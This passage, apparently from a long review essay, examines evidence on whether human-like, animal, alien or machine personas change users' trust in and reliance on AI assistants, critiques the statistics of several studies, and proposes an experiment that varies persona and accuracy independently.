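The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. When the assistant was only warm or only tailored, people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. The assistant that was both warm and tailored did about as well as the neutral, untailored one, and the 3.6-point difference between them could easily be chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, and that analogies about someone's hobby weakened arguments about a flood budget. They also think tailoring may suit a friendly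 assistant better than a neutral one. They did not test these explanations.

People's decisions, by contrast, differed little between versions of the assistant. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. The assistant evidently had a large influence, but neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed it. Only about 70 people per version had first approved the budget, so a comparison of any two versions could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

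Neither cue detectably changed trust either. People who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to switch, but how comfortable they felt relying on it (emotional trust) did not predict switching. If this pattern is general, a persona that only makes an assistant more likeable should have little effect on decisions. However, this is only an association, and participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant highly because they had just followed its advice.

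Participants in the experiment deferred to an AI system over human experts, but this cannot show that they relied on it too much, because the researchers wrote the scenario so that neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer. Testing whether human-likeness makes people accept errors requires a task with known answers in which the assistant sometimes gives bad advice.

### Planting errors in the advice

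In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 participants read a scripted conversation with a chatbot about coffee and heart health. One of the chatbot's three answers contained a factual error, and each answer linked to two pages with correct information. About half the participants saw a friendly chatbot that joked and used emojis, and the rest saw a scientific one that cited statistics and experts. Both versions made the same factual claims. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer.

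The persona made no significant difference to how often participants agreed with the chatbot, how many questions they got right, or how much they said they trusted it. But each participant saw only one planted error, so the test of overreliance rests on 57 answers. Some of those answers are hard to interpret. For example, one participant relied on the chatbot's false figure for a risky amount of caffeine but reasoned loosely from it and reached the correct answer.

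In a separate check, people most often described the scientific chatbot as a health expert and the friendly one as an online health influencer. The experiment therefore compares two human roles rather than a human persona and a machine one, and it suggests that sounding like an expert did not make the error much more convincing.

Degachi and colleagues report one effect of persona on behaviour. People opened the source pages more often with the friendly chatbot. A friendly tone could therefore encourage checking, but the evidence is fragile. Two-thirds of participants clicked on no links, while four people opened the pages more than 20 times each. The researchers used a Poisson model, a standard method for counts, which assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their mean once the model has accounted for differences between people. In the raw data the mean was 3.6 and the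 variance about 58. The model also estimated many interactions from few people, and its coefficient for persona was −71. A coefficient *b* multiplies the expected count by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>, so −71 alone would divide the expected number of visits by more than a million trillion trillion. The other terms in the model offset this, but coefficients of this size usually mean that the data cannot support the model.

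In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran a stronger test of errors with several AI advisers at once. Their 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. The correct answers came from real records. Participants made a prediction, read the advice and its reasons, and then predicted again. Each adviser was wrong in exactly 30% of cases.

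In one condition, a panel of three advisers had faces, names and a conversational tone. In some tasks, people found this panel more useful and thought it had more agency. On average, they did not feel more pressure to conform to it, and their predictions were no more or less accurate. Only about 30 people per task saw the human-like panel, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

How much people relied on the advisers depended more on whether the advisers agreed than on their faces. When the panel was nearly unanimous, people relied on it too much, and a single dissenting adviser weakened the pressure to go along. Agreement can be evidence that an answer is right, although advisers trained on the same data may share the same mistakes. The advisers' faces gave no such evidence, and people in this experiment seem to have treated them as uninformative.

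All these experiments are too small to reliably detect the effect that a weak chain would produce. Continuing the earlier example, suppose the cues raise perceived human-likeness by 0.32 standard deviations and each of the two remaining links has a strength of 0.3. The effect on reliance is then 0.32 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03 standard deviations. If people accepted half of an assistant's wrong answers without the cues, they would accept roughly 51% with them. An experiment would need about 19,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Accepting one more of every hundred wrong answers matters little to a single user, but the combined effect could matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

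### Which people, and for which tasks?

Effects in particular groups can also be larger than the average. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the same chatbot as more human-like (3.98 out of 5 on average) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.29). Part of that gap may arise because people in some countries choose the ends of a rating scale more readily.

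The second study can partly avoid this problem because it compares people within each country. In Brazil, human-like cues made people more willing to use the chatbot again, more engaged and more likely to see it as a friend, and people said they trusted it more. In Japan, the human-like design without the sociable manner made people less willing to use it again and less likely to see it as a friend, and they said they trusted it less. The researchers suggest that people in Japan are familiar with human-like machines and so notice when one seems inauthentic.

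Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations but not a small one. The country analysis also compares three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 tests. About five of them would look significant by chance even if the cues had no effect. The results within Brazil all point in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real difference, but the outcomes are related, so they don't confirm it independently. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory, and these results don't establish that Brazilians need a robotic chatbot and Japanese users don't.

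A user's knowledge of the subject may matter more than nationality. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use a financial advice system with different human-like designs. Among people who knew little about finance, those who found the system more human-like trusted its ability more and thought its recommendations were less risky to follow. Among people who knew a lot about finance, those who found it more human-like saw more risk.

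This is the most worrying evidence for the chain, since novices are the people least able to catch a bad investment tip. But the analysis was based on how human the system seemed to each person, not on which version they received. The researchers chose this measure because two people can find the same interface human to different degrees, but using it gives up the main benefit of random assignment. A trusting person may see the system as both more human and less risky, whatever its design. Perceiving less risk is also not the same as putting money into a bad fund.

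Other differences between users are harder to explain. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to switch to the assistant's side, even though they rated its competence lower. They may have overestimated their ability to judge its arguments. In the coffee experiment, people with low health literacy clicked on more links with the scientific chatbot than with the friendly one, perhaps because they found its language difficult. Only 17 people had low health literacy, and the doubts about the link-checking models apply here too.

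There is good evidence that human-like cues lead adults to anthropomorphize text chatbots, and people also write more to a chatbot that seems human. The cues raise trust little or not at all in casual conversation, though they may have a stronger effect on novices who ask about money. People who trust an assistant's competence do seem more likely to follow its advice, but the cues in these experiments did little to raise that trust. There is no good evidence that a name, a face or a warm tone makes people accept more wrong answers. Voices may have somewhat more influence, since Cohn and colleagues found that people rated the same answers as slightly more accurate when they were spoken. Wording that expresses doubt about a particular answer may matter more than any of these cues, and children may respond differently from adults.

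Human-like cues are most likely to lead to over-reliance when a person knows little about the subject, cannot easily check the answer and has something to lose. No experiment discussed here combined those conditions with planted errors and randomly assigned human-like cues. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had enough participants but studied only casual conversation, while Degachi and colleagues used a health question and a planted error but had only 57 participants. Reani and colleagues studied novices and financial advice but measured how risky the advice seemed, not whether people followed it when it was wrong.

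## Why might a non-human persona keep expectations in check?

Human-like cues have had little measurable effect on whether people accept wrong answers, so removing them may not achieve much either. Supporters of non-human personas hope to do more than remove them. They want an animal, an alien or a machine to give people different expectations, closer to what the assistant can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

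1. People expect of a persona what they expect of the kind of thing it resembles.
2. A human persona therefore leads them to expect abilities and duties that the assistant lacks.
3. Another kind of being leads them to expect less, or to expect things that fit the assistant better.
4. People whose expectations fit the assistant rely on it more accurately.

There is good evidence that people carry expectations over from whatever a persona resembles. In the travel-bot experiments, one sentence comparing the bot to a toddler lowered what people expected of it. Bodies can have similar effects. *MUFaSAA Dataset*, on robot body design, points out that people may expect a robot with a grasping arm to gesture with it too. But the argument holds only if people base their expectations mainly on the persona. Someone who has used chatbots for three years may expect the same of a new one whether it looks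 like a woman or a fox. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) supports this worry with a principle from web design, that people's experience of other systems shapes how they use the next one.

The claim that human personas raise expectations too high is more convincing for duties than for abilities. A patient who tells a nurse about chest pain expects her to call for help if he stops replying, but a chatbot with a nurse's face may do nothing. The chatbot's medical knowledge, however, may be as good as a nurse's. Milford, Herger and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs*, cite evidence that chatbots sometimes diagnose as accurately as human doctors.

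A persona that lowers expectations can also make them less accurate. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of questions about drug side effects and 50% of skin photographs. If a doctor persona makes a user expect 90% on both, her expectations are off by 5 and 40 points. If a cartoon seal makes her expect 30% on both, they are off by 65 and 20. The seal halves the gap for photographs but raises the average gap from 22.5 points to 42.5. To reduce both of the doctor persona's gaps, a persona would have to make her expect more on side effects than on photographs, and no familiar creature has that mix of abilities.

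Finally, a non-human persona only helps if users act on their expectations when they decide whether to accept an answer. A user who thinks of her assistant as a seal may still accept its figures when she is rushing to finish work.

### PARO, the seal robot

PARO is a furry therapy robot modelled on a baby harp seal. Takanori Shibata, a Japanese engineer, designed it for places that cannot keep animals, such as hospitals and nursing homes. He also built prototypes of a dog and a cat but, according to Gulf Times, found that patients compared them with real pets and "expected too much", while they accepted the seal. In Nagoya University's *Meet Paro, the robot baby seal*, he explains that a robot cat disappoints people because engineers cannot make it move like a real one. In JEF's *Mentally Soothing Robot "Paro"*, the developers write that they wanted a cute robot that people could not easily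 compare with a real animal.

The surveys behind this explanation are suggestive but weak. Shibata reports in *Human Robot Interaction for Psychological Enrichment* that 88 people rated the cat robot, and some complained that its body was hard or that it reacted differently from what they expected. Of 40 people asked about the seal, only one claimed to know seals precisely, and only one did not know them at all. Comparing the two robots is difficult because different people rated each one, and a hard body is a hardware fault whatever the species. In a later survey in Rome, described in Shibata, Wada and Tanie's *Subjective Evaluation of Seal Robot at the Japan Cultural Institute in Rome*, demonstrators explained the robot for about ten minutes before visitors touched it, so the visitors' expectations came partly from the demonstrators.

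The same seal also raised different expectations in different countries. BBVA OpenMind's *Life Innovation with Therapeutic Robot, Paro* summarises surveys of about 2,000 people in seven countries. People in Japan and South Korea accepted PARO as a pet but not for therapy, while people in Britain, Sweden and Italy accepted it for therapy but not as a pet. Americans accepted it as both. Designers therefore cannot assume that an animal will raise the same expectations in all users.

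PARO's success is also a poor guide to designing assistants that give advice. The robot makes no factual claims, so it can't give anyone a wrong answer to rely on. Its unfamiliar shape prevents disappointment because people have no standard to judge it by, but users need such a standard when deciding whether to trust a tax calculation. And if people fill the gaps with what they know about human beings, as the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism predicts, they might think of a talking seal as a person despite its appearance.

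A cute persona, such as a baby seal, may also make people less suspicious of a sales motive, so they may tell the assistant more and check its answers less. People also associate particular animals with particular traits. A dog suggests loyalty, for example, which would mislead users if the assistant favoured the products of the company that owns it. Both personas would increase people's trust in the assistant's goodwill, even if they lowered people's opinion of its ability.

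### Kismet, the infant robot

Cynthia Breazeal, a computer scientist at MIT, built the robot head Kismet to learn social skills from people. "Robots are in some ways like human infants," she says in Discover's *Babybot*, meaning unskilled and immature. She gave Kismet an expressive face, and drives that people had to satisfy as they would a baby's.

The infant role suited the robot because it also gave people the role of caregiver. MIT's *Closing Address* describes how human infants learn from far more skilled caregivers. An adult who sees a robot as an infant will speak simply, repeat herself and forgive mistakes, which is how a robot with few skills needs people to behave.

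Designers can also lower expectations with a human persona, such as Kismet's infant or the toddler in the travel-bot experiments. Apparent incompetence may therefore matter more than a non-human form. If so, an owl that looks like a professor could raise expectations more than a human baby would.

An infant persona also leads people to expect the assistant to improve. A parent who corrects a child's grammar hopes the child will eventually learn, but an assistant that keeps no memory between conversations will repeat its mistake the next day. And if the assistant is already better than its user at the task, the persona will lead her to spend time teaching it when she should be considering its answer.

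### Robots as a separate species

Ethorobotics, an approach drawn from the study of animal behaviour, treats robots as a separate species whose relationship with people resembles that between dogs and their owners. Dogs have lived with people for at least 18,000 years without looking human. They fit in because they have enough social skill to form attachments, respond to simple signals and learn from training. Under this approach, engineers start with a robot's job and surroundings, then choose a body that suits both. The robot may still have a human-like hand or simple speech if the job requires it.

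Giving each assistant a form tied to one job is a more promising way to calibrate trust than choosing an animal for its charm. People do not expect a guide dog to herd sheep, because they associate each kind of working dog with a particular job. Similarly, if an assistant for checking invoices had its own form and did nothing else, people could learn how far to trust it with invoices. Their trust would then have the specificity that Lee and See recommended.

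A general-purpose assistant, however, has no niche. The same program may plan a holiday and draft a will, and users can't infer from a single species how its abilities differ between the two tasks. People also learned what dogs can do by living with them, and dogs' abilities hardly change from year to year. An AI model's abilities can change greatly within a year, so what people learned about the old version may not apply to the new one.

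### The case for an alien doctor

Milford and colleagues apply similar thinking to medicine, but want the machine to look stranger. They propose a "xenomorphic" approach, in which designers give medical AIs forms as unlike humans as possible. An assistant might have four arms, three eyes, scaly skin and no nose. It would speak fluently in a distinctly non-human voice. They reject abstract shapes such as moving streams of light, because they believe people interact best with something that has a body.

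They begin by criticising attempts to design a trustworthy human face. Research on faces links trust to features such as brown eyes, an intense smile and professional clothing. To illustrate this, they asked ChatGPT to draw a doctor with all the recommended features and named her "Prof. Dr Medical AI". They object that much of this research ignores culture and that a single ideal face would entrench bias. A face that changed to match each patient might seem manipulative.

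Their main concern is the relationship between doctor and patient, which affects patients' health. They argue that illness threatens a person's sense of being whole, and that another human being, who can also suffer and die, has a special role in restoring it. A human-like AI would take the doctor's place but could not restore that sense. An AI that was obviously alien could offer a different relationship alongside the doctor's, much as therapy dogs do in hospitals.

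Keeping the two relationships apart would help patients understand who has a duty to care for them, but it would not show them when the AI is wrong. A patient can know that the four-armed creature is not her doctor and still follow its mistaken advice about a dose. The comparison with therapy animals doesn't address this problem either, because a dog comforts patients without recommending treatment. Milford and colleagues also hope that patients will form intimate bonds with the alien, which could make them trust its advice more.

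An alien doesn't necessarily suggest modest abilities either. Aliens in fiction often know far more than humans, and Milford and colleagues themselves compare the relationship to those people have imagined with gods and angels. A user who associates three eyes and scaly skin with superior intelligence may expect more of the assistant than she would of a family doctor.

Milford and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that an alien doctor might frighten vulnerable patients and that people will attribute human-like minds to it anyway. They also note that people already use ChatGPT in place of a doctor, although it has no human face. They take this as a reason to expect even more substitution if AI looks human. The same fact is equally a reason to doubt that looking alien would prevent substitution. The proposal is a philosophical argument, and they did not test it on patients.

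### Metaphors that stress the difference

So and colleagues argue that language models seem human partly because of the interface around the character. People use the models through chat windows borrowed from messaging apps, with turn-taking, blinking dots and pauses that resemble thought. In January 2026, Claude's interface showed its warning about mistakes in the smallest type on the screen. So and colleagues want designers to use metaphors that make the models' differences from people as visible as their similarities.

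So and colleagues place these metaphors on a spectrum. At one end, anti-anthropomorphism replaces human features with signs of the system behind the answers. An interface might show a fire that represents the energy a model uses, or a data centre that shows how the system is analysing the user. At the other end, hyper-anthropomorphism exaggerates human features until they become disturbing. One existing example is Eyecam, a webcam inside a realistic, blinking eye. So and colleagues also imagine an assistant dressed as a company employee who claps loudly after everything the user types, so that its praise seems hollow.

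Showing an AI as a fire can remind people of its electricity use, which is useful if they care about emissions, but the fire looks the same whether an answer is correct or invented. Exaggerated human features have the same weakness, and the evidence on eerie faces gives little reason to think that discomfort makes people check more. So and colleagues argue that some friction does help, citing research in which showing people several answers reduced overreliance. But people can compare several answers and see where they differ, which a clapping employee doesn't let them do.

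A metaphor can also become outdated. Another of their examples is a mechanical parrot that sits on the user's shoulder and speaks a language model's output. It illustrates the well-known criticism that such models imitate language without understanding it. Whether or not that criticism is right, a parrot gives users a poor idea of a system that can complete long software tasks, and a user who took the metaphor seriously would reject much good work.

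Their most useful suggestion for calibration is to use animations that help people understand what the assistant is doing while they wait, distinguishing between generating text, revising it and reasoning through a problem. If an assistant were reliable at revising but not at reasoning, distinct animations could help people trust it more for one than the other. The animations would have to reflect what the program was doing, and users would still need to learn how reliable it was at each task. So and colleagues present their designs as a provocation and leave tests of overreliance to future work.

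### When looking like a machine raises trust

A robotic persona can raise users' trust in an assistant before it has proved reliable, even though a plain robot seems a more honest choice for a machine than a seal or an alien. The persona can bring to mind the machine heuristic, which is the rule of thumb that machines are accurate and impartial. Many people also think machines are more secure than humans.

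Sundar and Kim, in *Machine Heuristic* (2019), tested the idea with 160 people who had to book a flight through either a machine or a human chat agent. After finding a flight, the agent asked for their credit card details. People were more willing to give these details to the machine, but only if they already believed that machines are more trustworthy than humans.

According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, participants only reported whether they intended to share their card number. With about 80 people per agent, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.44 standard deviations or more. Willingness to share a card number reflects a belief that machines do not gossip or steal, which is separate from believing their answers. Sundar warned that criminals could exploit this faith in machines. He also advised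 designers that identifying a system as a machine could increase trust in it, which is a reason for caution if a designer is worried about overtrust.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, ran a larger test in Germany. In their first experiment, 862 people read an article about a medical chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than physicians. The article stressed either the risks or the benefits of AI, and described the chatbot as precise and objective, as warm and empathetic, or as neither. The table shows how each description changed trust on a seven-point scale, compared with an article that used neither description. The figures for the article about benefits were calculated from the published coefficients.

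| Description of the chatbot | Article about risks | Article about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Precise and objective | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Warm and empathetic | +0.28 | −0.12 |

The machine-like description raised trust when the article was worrying and made no difference when it was encouraging. The results also fit the proposed mechanism, since people who read that description agreed more strongly that machines are accurate, and the more people agreed, the more they trusted the chatbot.

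In the second experiment, 868 people discussed brain–computer interfaces with either Kai, a chatbot with a human avatar and a warm manner, or InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and wrote concisely. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, but trust did not differ significantly and the machine heuristic played no detectable part. Silva Luna and colleagues conclude that people judge a machine by its precision when they read about it but by its responsiveness when they talk to it.

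The trust ratings give less support to that contrast. The second experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it could only compare the machine-like version with the human-like one. In the first experiment, the machine-like version was rated higher than the human-like one by 0.20 points after the article about risks and 0.12 after the article about benefits. In the second experiment's chat, the differences were 0.15 and 0.19. The two experiments agree closely, and both are consistent with a small advantage for the machine-like version or none at all. They measured only opinions, so they cannot show whether people accepted more errors from InfoBot than from Kai.

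People also hold some unflattering beliefs about machines. Yang and Sundar's scale in *Machine heuristic* (2024) links the rule of thumb to ideas of machines as expert, efficient and fair, but also as rigid. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* distinguishes a positive version of the heuristic, that machines are more accurate than people, from a negative one, that they cannot make subtle judgments. A robot persona might therefore raise trust in a calculation and lower it in advice about a friendship. That would help if the assistant's abilities followed the same pattern, but they may not. OpenAI's coding agents, for instance, fail at most complex coding for running finished models, the sort of technical work that people expect a machine to do well.

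### Can appearance compete with language?

Every persona discussed here, except PARO and Kismet, would speak or write through a language model. Its sentences may suggest a capable human being, whatever persona accompanies them. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues from earlier research that fluent, coherent language is one of the main things people use to decide whether to trust a chatbot. Prompt, confident and consistent replies then lead them to expect reliability, even if they cannot verify the answers.

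If fluent speech is the cue that matters most, Milford and colleagues' alien would keep it, because they want the alien to speak fluently. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants most often mentioned the flow of conversation when they explained what made a chatbot seem human or not, which supports this worry. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant's helpfulness had no detectable effect on how often it persuaded people. To keep expectations in check, a picture of a seal would have to make people more discerning, which the quality of the help did not do in that experiment.

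To find out whether appearance can influence users as much as language does, researchers need to vary the two separately. Reani and colleagues did this with a financial adviser, varying its picture (a human photograph or a computer), its name (a human name or "bot#156") and its conversational style (friendly small talk or distant and analytical). They think people process names and pictures quickly, and conversational style more deliberately. But because they analysed perceived human-likeness, their finding about novices does not show which cue had the most influence.

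Designers could also make a robot or animal persona's language less human. InfoBot's short, factual replies did this mildly, and people trusted it about as much as they trusted Kai. A fox that answers in three-word sentences would probably lower expectations further, but it would leave out the explanations and qualifications people need to judge whether an answer is right.

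## What happened when non-human personas were tested?

*Great Chain of Agents* (Jung, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) compared how 341 crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks, responded to the same chatbot with different personas. The chatbot led each worker through a set of questions about birds. It appeared as God, a trained professional, a dog, an avocado or a book, or had no persona at all.

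The characters come from the great chain of being, an old ranking of everything that exists, from God down through humans, animals and plants to objects. George Lakoff and Mark Turner argue that people still use this ranking unconsciously to understand one thing in terms of another, as when they call a stubborn man a rock. If so, a character's place in the ranking might affect how competent the chatbot seems.

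Some workers looked up a bird's scientific classification on Wikipedia, while others sorted photographs of birds by beak shape. They had to answer ten questions and could answer up to 26 more for extra pay. Each character had its own drawing and a few scripted lines. The dog, for example, opened with "Woof woof", and the avocado offered to nourish the worker through the task. Afterwards the workers filled in questionnaires. The figures below are simple averages of the two tasks' results.

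| Character | Engagement (1 to 5) | Mental load (0 to 100) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 20.2 | 3.49 |
| God | 3.68 | 33.3 | 3.59 |
| Trained professional | 3.74 | 27.7 | 3.59 |
| Dog | 3.91 | 24.3 | 3.59 |
| Avocado | 3.69 | 27.1 | 3.56 |
| Book | 3.54 | 18.2 | 3.38 |

Workers found the dog significantly more engaging than the book. Their mental load was lower with the book than with God, the professional or the avocado, but they enjoyed the work less with it than with the professional, the dog or no character. Mental load was also higher with God than with no character. Jung and colleagues suggest that workers who value their independence may have disliked taking orders from God.

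Some of these differences may be due to chance. Jung and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.008 for comparing pairs of characters, which corrects for six comparisons. But six versions of the chatbot make 15 pairs, which would require a threshold of about 0.0033.

Neither trust nor the accuracy of the workers' answers differed significantly between characters. The dog and the professional had almost identical trust scores, but with about 57 workers per character, the true difference between them could be about a third of a point in either direction. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect on trust but weak evidence against a small one. The study nevertheless concludes that such metaphors can affect workers' trust, which its results do not support.

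The choice of characters also limits what the result means. Jung and colleagues wanted characters that people already saw as both warm and competent. They chose the avocado and the book because these scored highest overall when about 100 people rated five plants and five objects. They chose the dog and the professional because earlier studies had found that people rated both highly. God was the only character chosen without such a check. If non-human personas restrain trust by making an assistant seem less able, this selection removed much of the difference that would have produced the effect. The experiment mainly tested whether being non-human matters in itself, and found little sign that it does.

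The chatbot also gave no advice. It asked questions and the workers answered them, so "accuracy" here means how well the workers identified birds. They had no answers from the chatbot to accept or reject, so they may have taken a question about trusting it to mean little more than whether it ran the task properly.

### The competent cat

In *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?* (Zhang, Wang and Peng, 2026), 42 Chinese university students talked to three virtual doctors about stress and how to cope with it. One was a woman in the role of a clinician, one was a cat, and one was a sphere with eyes and hands. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with the same instructions. Each student talked to every doctor for 15 to 20 minutes, in varying order, and rated each one from 1 to 5.

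| Average rating | Cat | Human | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.41 | 3.06 | 2.84 |
| Emotional resonance | 3.38 | 2.90 | 2.68 |
| Presence | 3.21 | 2.93 | 2.70 |
| Warmth and approachability | 3.75 | 3.14 | 3.02 |
| Appearance | 3.61 | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| Satisfaction | 3.49 | 2.88 | 2.61 |

The competence rating covered professionalism, expertise and confidence in the doctor's guidance. An animal persona is supposed to lower people's expectations of these qualities, yet the same language model seemed most expert as a cat. The study did not measure trust or reliance directly, but if the competence ratings reflect how much students would believe the doctor, the cat persona could increase overtrust.

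The cat came first on all six ratings, including appearance, so the students may simply have liked it and rated it higher on everything. The human doctor was also a weak comparison. Students gave her only 2.87 out of 5 for human-likeness and 3.14 for eeriness, so a better-drawn clinician might have been rated above the cat. People do not respond to all non-human characters in the same way, since the cat came first and the sphere came last.

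Zhang and colleagues also recorded heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which tends to rise when people relax. It rose most after the students talked to the cat, although their reported moods did not differ significantly between doctors. A relaxed patient may talk more openly, but we have no reason to think she will be better at spotting bad advice.

The physical measurements also need rechecking. For one measure of heart-rate variability, the paper reports an *F* statistic of 11.92 with 2 and 82 degrees of freedom. This implies an effect size of (2 × 11.92) / (2 × 11.92 + 82), or about 0.23, but the paper gives 0.33. The reported average age of the whole group (21.1) is also impossible, because it is lower than the averages for both the men (23.4) and the women (21.6).

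The 2025 preprint of *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?* has the same main results and the same inconsistencies. The published version adds that conversations with all three doctors were about equally long, so longer conversations do not explain the cat's ratings. It also acknowledges that the researchers did not log how quickly each doctor replied, so one may have seemed better because it was faster. One hypothesis changed between the versions, after the data had been collected. The preprint predicted that people would at first avoid looking at the human doctor's face, while the published paper predicts only that they may be slower to look at it.

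### Why customers preferred a human face

*Human or AI Customer Service?*, by Cao, Liu and colleagues, compared four kinds of chatbot avatar: human, caricature, animal and functional. The human and caricature avatars made the chatbot seem warmer, more competent and more trustworthy than the other two did. Eye tracking showed that people also looked at them more often and for longer.

The timing of the ratings may explain part of the difference. Cao and colleagues studied first impressions, while Zhang and colleagues asked for ratings after a conversation. The travel-bot experiments showed that a persona can put people off before a conversation and still please them after it. The subject may matter too, because users may want comfort from a cat when talking about stress but a person's help when a parcel is missing. Neither study tested these explanations.

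Another possibility is that some customers thought they were dealing with a person. Cao and colleagues found that people were more likely to mistake a chatbot for a human when its avatar looked more human. A customer who makes that mistake may trust the chatbot because she believes an employee is answering, and she could then expect too much of it. The remedy might be a clear label rather than an animal persona. The students in the virtual-doctor study, however, knew they were testing an artificial system.

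Eye tracking does not resolve the disagreement, because people looked most at whichever avatar they rated highest. In the virtual-doctor study, the doctor's face took up 58% of the time students spent looking at either the face or the conversation text when the doctor was a cat, 51% when it was a human and 31% when it was a sphere. An attractive face may compete with the text for attention, but according to the preprint, students also spent more total time looking at the text when the doctor was a cat, so the cat did not stop them reading. These looking times do not show whether students checked that the answers were true.

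Older research on avatars was also inconsistent. Jung and colleagues describe one study in which less human-like images seemed more credible and likeable, and another in which more human-like ones did. In a third, older adults found animal avatars more attractive. Designers therefore cannot assume that an animal persona will raise or lower trust without testing that particular animal in its intended setting.

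### Changing the persona with the conversation

Most commercial voice assistants use one persona for every kind of conversation. Desai, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces*, tried changing the persona to suit the conversation. Earlier research had found that people compare the same assistant to a butler when they give it orders, a librarian or search engine when they want facts, and a companion when they chat. They also compare it to non-human things, such as a calculator, an encyclopaedia, a genie or a ghost.

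In their first study, Desai and colleagues used responses from 130 people to match metaphors to four situations: giving commands, looking for information, chatting, and recovering from an error. In the second, 91 people evaluated one voice assistant whose metaphor changed with the situation and one that kept the usual assistant persona. They found the changing version more enjoyable and likeable, and were more willing to adopt it. The researchers also measured trust and perceived intelligence, but did not highlight gains in either. Preferences for particular metaphors varied between people, so the researchers recommend personalisation.

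This experiment compares a changing persona with a constant one, so it cannot show whether non-human metaphors work better than human ones. The four situations also don't correspond to how reliable an assistant is. Asking for the capital of Japan and asking about a rare drug interaction are both requests for information. If the assistant sounds like a librarian both times, it may encourage the same confidence in both answers.

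### Does conversation matter more than the body?

Children may treat a chatbot as a person even when it looks nothing like one. In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies of under-18s using chatbots built on language models. They identified four things that encourage children to anthropomorphise a chatbot: a human-like persona, supportive companionship, help that adapts to the child, and a non-human body, such as that of a fantasy character. Supporters of non-human personas would expect a non-human body to have the opposite effect.

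Jayathilake and Ma argue that coherent conversation is enough to make children anthropomorphise a chatbot. Some of the characters look nothing like people, but all of them converse fluently. If children respond to all of them as social beings, the conversation is a likely cause. The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism supports this, since a child knows fluent conversation almost entirely from people.

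The review cannot establish by itself that conversation causes anthropomorphism. It is better evidence that a non-human body does not prevent it. The review included only studies in which children interacted with a chatbot, so it had no silent characters for comparison. Children readily attribute thoughts and feelings to silent toys, and stories have taught them that animals and trees can talk, so they might have anthropomorphized these characters without any conversation. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers could give some children a character that converses, some the same character playing fixed recordings, and others a silent version.

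Two studies suggest something similar in adults. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' chatbot seemed only slightly less human with a robot icon and a machine-like style than with a human icon and name. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, the avocado persona spoke fluent English, and workers trusted it about as much as the professional persona. If users respond mainly to the conversation, we would expect such small differences, because every version could converse.

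Anthropomorphism could also affect what children learn from an assistant's mistakes. Jayathilake and Ma found that children use human stories to explain breakdowns in conversation. For example, a child might decide that a chatbot gave a strange answer because it was tired, and so expect it to do better tomorrow. But their review also discusses a theory that surprising errors lead children towards a more accurate idea of how AI works. The outcome probably depends on whether the child can recognise the error and whether anyone explains it.

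### Liking, trust and accepted advice

The adult studies tell us much more about what people thought of non-human personas than about what they would accept from them.

| Study | Liking or experience | Stated trust | Acceptance of right and wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Dog more engaging than book | No significant difference | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cat rated highest | Not measured, but cat seemed most competent | Not measured |
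| Cao and colleagues | Human and caricature seemed warmer | Higher for human and caricature | Not measured |
| Desai and colleagues | Changing persona more enjoyable and likeable | Measured, but not among the highlighted gains | Not measured |

The experiments by Kulms and Kopp and by Hapsari and colleagues, which compared human and machine advisers, come closer to filling the last column. They suggest that people can learn from an adviser's record regardless of how the adviser looks. But participants in both could see how the advice turned out, and the non-human advisers were all machines. Neither tested what happens when people take advice from a cat persona and cannot tell whether the advice is right.

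### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary the persona and the assistant's accuracy independently, then record which answers people accept. Each participant could use the assistant for two tasks with known answers, such as solving hard arithmetic problems and identifying the emotion an actor portrays in a short recording. For half the participants, the assistant would get 90% of the arithmetic problems and 40% of the emotions right. For the other half, it would get 40% of the arithmetic problems and 90% of the emotions right.

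The reversal is needed because a persona can match an assistant's strengths by chance. If people trust a robot more with arithmetic than with emotions, a robot persona will appear to improve calibration whenever the assistant is better at arithmetic. The invented figures below show how the reversal would expose this problem. They count errors over 100 questions of each type, as in the first worked example.

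| Possible effect of a robot persona | Answers accepted | Errors if assistant is better at arithmetic | Errors if assistant is better at emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% on both tasks | 91 | 91 |
| General caution | 50% on both tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Stereotyped trust | 80% of arithmetic, 50% of emotions | 76 | 106 |
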